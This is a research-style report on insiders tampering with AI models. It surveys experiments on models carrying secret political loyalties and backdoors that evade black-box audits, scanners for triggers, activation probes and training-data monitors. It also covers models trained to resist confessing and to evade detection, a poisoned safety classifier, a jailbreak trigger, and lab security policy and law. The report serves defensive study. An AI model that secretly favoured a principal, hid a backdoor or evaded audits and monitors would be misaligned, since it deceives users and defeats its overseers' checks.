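Lamerton and Roger built the models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* to find out whether testers who saw only a model's outputs could detect a loyalty. Their three main models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

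The researchers questioned the models in five ways. They asked directly, wrote the start of the model's answer, wrote the start of its private notes, had it continue plain text instead of a chat, and let it write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 answers for each method, model and level of knowledge. They also used Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations on its own.

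| What the testers knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little different from unaltered models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little different from unaltered models |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% | Little different from unaltered models |
| The politician it serves | 4.7% on average, 17% for the best method on one model | Little different from unaltered models |
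| Both the situation and the politician | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50%, but also in 70% for one unaltered model |

Testers who did not know the politician's name got no revealing answers in 1,350 attempts. When the tester knew the name, 4.7% of answers revealed the loyalty. At that rate, a tester who asked 100 times, which takes little effort, would almost certainly see it at least once.

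The 70% in the last row is a serious false-alarm problem. The smallest unaltered model produced loyal-looking answers more often than the loyal model of the same size, probably because small models tend to go along with extreme requests. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the questions using four other politicians' names. The 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for its own politician and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. That difference is much better evidence of a loyalty than the 18% alone.

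The samples were small, and the loyalty did not always appear in Petri's conversations even when Petri had every detail. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a weak loyalty more than a well-hidden one.

AuditBench tested a larger model and more kinds of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

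With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It needed only the suspect model's outputs, and used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed the activations helped less, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to investigate. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model then produced false confessions.

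The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But it had also been told that every version had a planted behaviour, so these results don't measure how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model.

### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up the TrojAI programme in 2019 to inspect models after training, because organisations that acquire a model often can't see the data it was trained on. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but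 it was arguably the programme's most successful method. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models.

Scanners can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a model's training photographs stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans, and an attacker can exploit them in the same way as deliberate ones. Finding a real weakness therefore doesn't prove sabotage, and a lab that treated every alarm as evidence of an insider would investigate innocent staff. The programme also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model.

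Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner for language models that takes advantage of how well models memorise poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Prompt the model so that it repeats pieces of its fine-tuning data.
2. Pick out the strings that recur most often.
3. Score each string for signs that it is a trigger, such as making the model's output unusually predictable.
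4. Add the best candidates to ordinary requests and check whether the answers change.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It didn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

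Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends its scanner as one of several defences, because it works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response and may miss other kinds. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler search on models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that testers had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had neither a clean model for comparison nor the training data, which an attacker might have deleted. The search added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 requests and ranked the triggers by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

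However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. The experiment shows that testers could often recognise a trigger if they tried it, which is much easier than finding one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 300 million years.

False alarms were common too. One model was supposed to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, but it complied with 53% of them when given a typical wrong token. In another model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. A tester would notice that something was wrong with these models but could not tell which token was the trigger.

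### Reading the activations

A model's activations can reveal a trigger before the model answers. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2024 on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, using a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a randomly chosen triggered request scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good results in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger.

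But a probe can't detect a backdoor during testing unless testers send the trigger. It may be more useful after release, when the attacker has to send the trigger to benefit from the backdoor. Even a very accurate probe would then raise many false alarms, because triggers are rare. If one request in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every request that contained the trigger.

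Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use activations to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another method requires a clean model but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests. The clean model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, so the two still differ on requests related to the trigger. A person then reads the requests where they differ most.

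The researchers tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 518 groups of requests, most of them on everyday subjects. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first among the groups, even though they did not sound obsessed. The method did worse on possible censorship of Chinese politics in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group ranked in the top ten. Some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, so a person still has to decide whether the result is suspicious.

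A lab is well placed to use this method because its own earlier checkpoints could serve as the clean model, but the method would fail if the insider had already altered them.

### A loyalty without a fixed trigger

Scanners mostly look for a link between a particular input and a particular response. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a full secret loyalty may contain no such link, because the model decides when and how to help its principal. It might slant a market report for one customer but not for the next, because the second conversation looks like a test. Testers would then have no trigger phrase to find, and each slanted answer might look like an honest opinion.

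Some of the models in ToxScreen wrote negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, and the request didn't need a special trigger word. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because only a tester who already suspected a bias against that person would know what to ask.

Although a trigger could be almost anything, only a limited number of governments, companies and people are plausible principals, so testers can list them and check each one. For example, they could show the model pairs of proposals that differ only in who would benefit. If the model chose the principal's proposal 55% of the time, about 800 pairs would give testers an 80% chance of distinguishing this from chance. Checking 25 possible principals would take 20,000 pairs, which is feasible. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 of the candidates the model doesn't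 favor would also look suspicious, so testers would need to retest any that did.

Testing takes many more conversations if the loyalty appears only in certain situations. Lamerton and Roger consider testing every combination of principal and situation, with about 20 conversations for each. For 25 principals and 1,000 situations, that is 500,000 conversations, and the situation that triggers the loyalty might still not be among those tested. A loyalty that appeared in more situations would give testers more chances to see it, unless the model could tell when it was being tested.

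The essay suggests checking a model's reasoning and activations for signs that it is considering whether to help its principal, since these might appear even when it decides not to act. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that loyalty to a company may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the company.

People also disagree about how hard such a loyalty would be to create. The essay argues that it should take much more training data than a simple backdoor, which would give data filters more chances to catch it. A commenter replied that a large model has already learned about the Chinese Communist Party, its aims and how a secret supporter would behave, so training would only have to connect that behaviour to a cue. The essay's author agreed that training wouldn't need to supply those facts, but said that getting the model to pursue someone's interests reliably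 would still be harder than training it to give a fixed response.

The limited evidence supports the author. Lamerton and Roger found that a model learned a fixed-phrase backdoor from less than a sixtieth of the examples it needed to learn their loyalty. But that model had only 7 billion parameters and had learned far less than a frontier model, so the commenter could still be right about frontier models, which matter most.

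### Reading the training data

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models was much easier to find in the training data than in the models' answers. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. For each mixture, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 randomly chosen conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of the data poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Number of those that were poisoned |
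|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Even when testers knew the politician's name, no method got the models trained on these mixtures to reveal the loyalty in more than about 3% of answers.

The monitor seems to have caught between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest, though the counts are tiny. At those rates, a dataset of a million examples with 250 poisoned ones would produce about 100 correct alarms and 20,000 false ones. Reading every flagged example at 30 seconds each would take about 170 hours, compared with about 8,300 hours for the whole dataset.

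The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were unusually easy to recognise. Draganov and colleagues' altered examples looked harmless and got past data filters. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, questioning the finished model sometimes revealed the planted attitude when those filters had failed, but it worked less well when the attitude depended on a trigger. Testers therefore have a better chance of detecting tampering if they can examine both the data and the model rather than only one.

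### When the insider knows the tests

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders' technical capability as high because insiders have legitimate access and know the lab's systems. They may also know which tests a model has to pass before release, so a good result on those tests is weaker evidence against tampering by an employee than against tampering by an outsider.

Most of the detection rates above come from models that nobody had prepared for the test, so they may be too high for models altered by a well-informed insider. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, which gives some idea of the difference. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had received the stronger form of this training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage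 points. The two groups had also learned their behaviours in different ways, so preparation for questioning explains only part of the gap.

A model's activations may be harder to disguise than its answers. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to train their Harry Potter model to evade their own detection method. In the version that evaded it best, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

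An insider might also tamper with the tools a lab uses to monitor its models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues, in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens conversations for harmful content. The classifier's performance fell so little that testers trying to break it could have missed the change.

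Outside testers can make an insider's knowledge less useful by writing some of their own tests, keeping them secret from the lab's staff and running them with their own tools. They also need the weights and the training data, because secret tests would not make up for seeing only the model's outputs. Outputs alone were not enough for the fourth team in Marks and colleagues' game or for Lamerton and Roger's uninformed testers. The training data should come directly from signed, write-once records, because an insider who prepared the files could leave out the altered examples.

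Giving outsiders this much access would make them insiders, so labs have a security reason to hesitate. A lab could have them work on its own machines with read-only access, so they could inspect the model and the data without changing either. The lab would still have to guard against one of them stealing the weights.

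## Do staff vetting, lab security policies and the law cover tampering?

Staff vetting, lab security policies and the law cover tampering in part. Vetting and monitoring can expose dishonest employees whatever they plan to do, but both have often failed at organisations that relied on them. Labs' published security policies deal mainly with stolen weights. California's AI law and the EU's code of practice mention tampering but leave most of the details to companies. In US criminal law, the closest fit is a computer-fraud offence based on damage, and no court is known to have applied it to an AI model.

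### Why background checks are not enough

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, draws ten lessons from failures at carefully guarded organisations. One is not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. A check covers someone's past, but an employee may run into debt, change political beliefs or receive a threat years after joining. Repeating the check doesn't always help. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Criminals can also force honest people to help them. In 2004 a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage until the officials helped it steal £26.5 million.

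Bunn and Sagan also say that organisations misread obvious warning signs. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, yet his superiors kept writing favourable evaluations of him.

Grievances matter as much as loyalties. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. ByteDance's account of Tian Keyu, the intern who was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, fits this pattern, and no check at hiring could have predicted his grievance. Managers may prevent some sabotage by settling such disputes early, but this does less to prevent subversion, because someone working for a foreign state has every reason to seem content.

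People who work in personnel security claim only limited success for it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the field's ideas to AI systems that act as insiders, describes the risk from human insiders as hard to understand and manage even after decades of effort.

Vetting works best against planted insiders who lie about who they are. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, said people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. A lab can meet applicants in person, check their documents and call former employers. It has no equivalent test for recruited insiders, whose names and qualifications are genuine. Anthropic also warned in the filing that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

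### Monitoring, closed-off areas and reporting

Labs now also monitor employees after hiring them. Constantin, summarising Financial Times reporting, writes that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security.

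This kind of monitoring works better for detecting theft than tampering. A data engineer who tampers with a dataset may do nothing that looks unusual, because altering datasets is part of the job. To notice the tampering, the security team would need help from someone who understands why that dataset should or shouldn't have changed.

The labs have also divided up their offices. Constantin reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building, which even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These divisions limit what one employee can learn or steal, and also what one employee can alter if the lab divides write access along the same lines. But fewer people work on a closed project and might notice a strange file, so the lab needs to let someone outside the project inspect its data and code.

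Reporting channels have worked better in the known cases than their low cost would suggest. A Tesla employee stopped a plot by telling the company about a bribe. But a channel needs managers who act on reports. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people, that some staff were raising concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

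Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 interview that the company had reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and later cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Whoever is right, employees are less likely to warn about security problems if they believe they could be fired for it.

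### Nationality and security clearances

Those who want to screen people by nationality argue that a government has more power over its own citizens, especially if they have family at home. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited that law when they asked the US energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to national laboratories. The laboratories received more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). The senators have also introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access for people from adversary countries. Their proposals cover government laboratories, not AI companies, but the argument would apply to both.

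The main objection to excluding people by nationality is that American AI research depends on the people who would be excluded. MacroPolo, a former US think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that such a rule would shrink US research capacity, send talent elsewhere and speed up China's own development, but accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose vetting based on individual risk, which they argue would let US labs protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers.

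A nationality rule might exclude many innocent people and still miss some insiders. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 from a country it distrusts, and five of the 5,000 secretly work for foreign states. Even if three of those five are among the 1,000, excluding all 1,000 would remove 997 innocent people and leave two insiders in place. The distrusted country would also have a strong incentive to recruit from the other 4,000.

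The documented cases give some support to both sides of the debate over excluding people by nationality or foreign ties. Linwei Ding was a Chinese national, and Ali Alzabarah was Saudi. But Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen, and the North Korean IT workers passed as Americans. A rule against hiring people with Russian ties might have excluded the Tesla employee who reported the bribe. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security.

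Researchers who commented on the October 2026 arrest at OpenAI wanted companies to limit more tightly which sensitive information employees can reach, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*. Such limits apply to employees of every nationality. The accused engineer was the company's only Saudi employee, and his LinkedIn profile listed a second role at a Saudi investment firm, according to Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*. A lab can ask all its employees to declare outside jobs, though having one is not evidence of wrongdoing.

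Government security clearances would involve more thorough vetting. Investigators interview an applicant's acquaintances and examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, and automated checks of official records continue afterwards. But the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and only for work that requires classified information. A lab that required them for everyone would lose many of its researchers. It could require them only for a few staff, such as the administrators who control the logs. Ames and Edward Snowden both held clearances, so the lab would still need other controls on those staff.

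Vetting people according to what their jobs let them change is fairer, and probably more effective, than vetting them by nationality. Someone who can alter the final fine-tuning data alone deserves closer checks than someone who builds the company's website.

### China's limits on its own AI staff

China has similar concerns about its own AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or that the US might detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who travel must report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they did and whom they met. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

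In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security also warned publicly that poisoned training data was a threat to national security, though it was concerned more with false and harmful material in general than with disloyal staff.

A travel ban makes meetings abroad harder, and it also stops valuable researchers from taking jobs elsewhere. It doesn't stop recruiters from messaging employees or visiting them at home, as Egor Kriuchkov did in Nevada. A duty to report trips is milder, and US labs could copy it for a few sensitive jobs. Ding spent months in China meeting investors for a company Google didn't know about. A reporting rule would have given Google a reason to ask questions, although he could have lied.

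### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for AI lab security comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes 38 ways to steal a model. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab should stop | Measures aimed at staff |
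|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who try easy targets | Regular training and drills; insiders are outside the threat model |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An insider threat programme, joint approval for sensitive access and a way to report risks |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A more advanced programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors |
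| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone and personal protection for key staff |

RAND first counts insiders as attackers at security level 3, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at level 2. A level 3 lab should be able to withstand a disgruntled employee acting alone. An employee working for an intelligence service could get money, training and technical help from it, so a lab facing that threat would probably need level 4 or 5. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach level 5.

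RAND's security levels measure only protection against theft. RAND says protecting a model's integrity is important but leaves it out, and it omits training data poisoning from its list of attacks because poisoning is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. A lab could therefore meet the standard for level 4 and still let one researcher rewrite its fine-tuning data.

Some of RAND's measures would help anyway. At level 3, a lab regularly compares its systems with a clean reference copy, which might have exposed the altered software that Tian's former colleagues say he put on shared machines. Detailed logs and joint approval for sensitive actions also help against both kinds of insider.

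RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a lab couldn't be secure unless it cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. A limit meant to prevent tampering would also have to cover everyone who can change the data and code used to produce the weights, which is probably a much larger group.

Banerjee and Aarne say there is no equivalent framework for integrity. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on it, and intelligence agencies to test labs' defences with mock attacks. They also propose a centre where labs and national security agencies could share information about threats. The centre could help with planted insiders, because someone caught at one lab might apply to another under a new name.

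### What the labs promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. On 22 May 2025 the company activated the set called ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and stricter management of changes to its systems. It said the controls were meant to make the weights harder to steal.

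Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard about a week earlier. The revised policy excluded from its scope "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with a way to reach the weights, and any insider compromised by a state.

The standard therefore did not cover a post-training researcher recruited by a foreign state, even one without access to the weights. Excluded employees still face some controls, such as two-party authorisation, but Anthropic did not promise that these would stop them.

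Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, moved further towards covering tampering. Anthropic published a roadmap alongside it with a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work. The company plans to have AI search those records for worrying behaviour by people and AI models. This could expose an altered dataset as well as a stolen file. But Anthropic describes the roadmap as public goals, which is a weaker promise than the old policy's requirement to have safeguards before releasing a model.

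OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", as quoted by Delaney and colleagues. That wording would cover an employee who secretly weakened a model's refusals, but it sets a goal without specifying how OpenAI would detect the change.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels, recommending level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's levels concern theft rather than tampering, and level 2 leaves out insiders, so the framework has the same two gaps. Google's Borg system goes further than this policy by stopping engineers from running most unreviewed code, which shows that a lab's public policy can understate its protection against tampering.

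xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 says that the company's security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This covers neither foreign states nor unauthorised changes, although two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions had embarrassed the company earlier that year. xAI made its promises about reviewing prompts separately, and they apply to the prompts and not to the weights.

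Anthropic's roadmap comes closest of the four labs' documents to addressing an employee who alters training data. The security policies of Google DeepMind and xAI focus mostly on preventing model weights from leaking, and OpenAI's wording is broad but not specific.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This is the clearest wording on tampering in the three sets of rules because it explicitly covers both modification and insiders.

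The law mentions weights but not training data or code, so it may not clearly cover an insider who poisons a dataset that the lab then trains on in the normal way. A lawyer could argue that nobody modified the weights without authorisation, because the lab approved the training run. The opposite reading is also reasonable, since the insider indirectly caused an unauthorised change to the weights.

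The other weakness is that companies choose their own safeguards. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan a company has to follow. A lab could comply by describing weak protection against tampering and then providing it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its plan.

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would generally not have to report it under that provision, so other labs might never learn how the insider did it.

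The law's protection for employees may be more useful. Large developers must let certain safety staff raise concerns anonymously and must update them monthly on the company's response. However, the protection covers catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, so a suspicion that a colleague has made a model politically biased might not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law, and Delaney and colleagues describe the two texts as substantially identical. Companies therefore have the same duty to describe how they protect against unauthorised modification by internal parties, but New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

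Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention data poisoning. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Article 15 does mention data poisoning, but it covers high-risk uses such as hiring.

Companies can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its main security commitment concerns "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" and does not mention modification. An appendix on insider threats covers tampering. Its suggested measures include background checks on people who can read or write unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The appendix also covers sabotage by AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code,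 and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

| Rules | Wording on unauthorised change | Wording on insiders | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Modification of unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Only "adequate" cybersecurity | None | In force and enforceable |
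| Code of Practice (EU) | Tampered training data, in an appendix | Background checks and other measures | Voluntary |

California's binding rule doesn't mention data, but the EU's non-binding code does. A lab that followed the stronger part of each would protect its weights and check its training data for tampering by staff.

### What a prosecutor could charge

Federal trade-secret law is written mainly for theft, but it also covers some changes. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to copy, alter or destroy a trade secret without authorisation. A lab's unreleased weights would almost certainly count as a trade secret if the lab took reasonable steps to protect them. The two main offences differ in the intent that prosecutors have to prove:

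- Economic espionage requires an intended or known benefit to a foreign government or its agents. The maximum sentence is 15 years.
- Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and an intent or knowledge that this will harm the owner. The maximum is 10 years.

The theft offence fits tampering poorly. An employee who makes a model favour a foreign government's policies, for example, takes nothing that could be sold. The espionage offence fits better, because the benefit to the government need not be economic. But prosecutors would have to prove the link to a government, and the espionage case against Ding failed on that point.

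Several offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, require someone to enter a computer without permission or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database and his improper motive did not matter. By the same reasoning, a data engineer with permission to edit a dataset does not exceed that access by editing it for a bad purpose.

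One offence in the act avoids this problem because it doesn't require unauthorised access. It applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program, code, command or information and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The sentence can reach 10 years if, for example, the losses exceed $5,000 in a year, and retraining a large model would easily cost more than that.

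Courts have applied the damage offence to insiders. Michael Thomas, who worked in IT at a Texas software company, deleted more than 600 files before leaving his job. He argued that deleting files was part of his work. In 2017 a federal appeal court upheld his conviction, because his employer had never authorised him to cause that damage.

Davis Lu, a software developer at an Ohio company, did something closer to planting a backdoor. He wrote code that would lock other employees out if the company disabled his account. The company disabled it in 2019, and thousands of users lost access. A jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

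These precedents suggest that permission to edit a dataset would not protect someone who had secretly poisoned it. But the damage in those cases was obvious, because Thomas deleted files and Lu crashed systems. A backdoored model may pass all its tests and serve customers normally, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court that teaching it a hidden behaviour impairs its integrity. The wording of the act supports that argument, but no published decision seems to have settled the point.

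Proving intent would be harder still, because researchers routinely choose and rewrite training examples, and many of their choices turn out badly. A defendant could say that they honestly considered a slanted set of political examples neutral. A fixed trigger that makes a coding model write insecure software would be much harder to explain away. Prosecutors would want the original dataset, a record of who changed it and evidence of contact with an outsider. If the lab's policies said that nobody may add undisclosed behaviour to a model, an employee would find it difficult to claim that the change was authorised.

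Prosecutors might avoid these questions by charging the person with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, as they did with Abouammo. That charge requires no theft or damage, but it does require evidence that a government directed the person, so it would not cover an employee who acted out of conviction. A separate sabotage law punishes anyone who deliberately makes defective national-defence material to harm US defence. A model built for the military might qualify, but that too is untested.

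British law is clearer, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The National Security Act 2023 made sabotage for a foreign power an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment. Under the Act, damage includes alteration, and the assets covered include electronic systems and information. Prosecutors must show that the person acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one, and that the person knew, or should have known, that their purpose was harmful to the UK's safety or interests. An employee who altered a model over a workplace grievance would not meet that test, so prosecutors would have to use the UK's ordinary computer-misuse law.

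## How likely is tampering compared with theft and with other routes?

If a foreign intelligence service had someone inside an AI lab in late 2026, it would probably ask that person to steal rather than tamper. Stolen material is useful at once, and the service can check what it has received. A tampered model is useful only if the lab releases it, the right people use it and the change still works when they do. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has counted attempts of either kind and most published estimates are expert opinion.

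### A state's four options

Court records show what some recruiters have paid or offered employees. Abouammo received at least $200,000 and a luxury watch, and Kriuchkov offered the Tesla employee $1 million. Planting an employee can take longer and cost more, because a state may train a candidate for years before the person applies. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call this method costly but highly effective. The 20 experts they consulted considered the most serious threat to a lab's research secrets to be human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees.

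Attackers can break in remotely without recruiting an insider. On the scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, a standard operation by a leading state is defined as one involving about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, and a top-priority operation as one involving 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion. These figures define the categories and are not measured costs. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* gives a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. But RAND points out that a state that already has the staff and tools pays much less for one more operation. Intruders can also tamper as well as steal. RAND cites a 2010 Wired report that the hackers behind a well-known attack on Google had been able to alter source code.

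Publishing poisoned web pages is the cheapest option and gives an attacker the least control. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles through roughly 150 websites, apparently for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model. In one preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage, where a chatbot searching the web may find nothing better. But public text can create a working trigger by accident. Banerjee reports that typing "!Pliny" alone removed Grok 4's safety guardrails, because xAI had trained it on X posts full of Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

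The routes also differ in how long the attacker's gain lasts. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching a stolen model's performance two years later would take about an eighth as much computing power. Stolen methods keep their value longer. A state that had learned how to train models on human feedback before anyone published the technique could have improved every later model it built, if it had the chips, data and engineers. Tampering with a model stops helping the attacker when users move to the next one, unless the next one inherits the change.

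| Route | Cost to a state | Control over the result | Risk of exposure | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider steals | Low to moderate | High | Copying leaves traces, but one theft may be enough | Months for weights, often years for methods |
| Insider tampers | Moderate, because the person needs the right skills and job | Uncertain | Little to notice at first, but the risk returns with each new model | Until the lab replaces the model, unless the change carries over |
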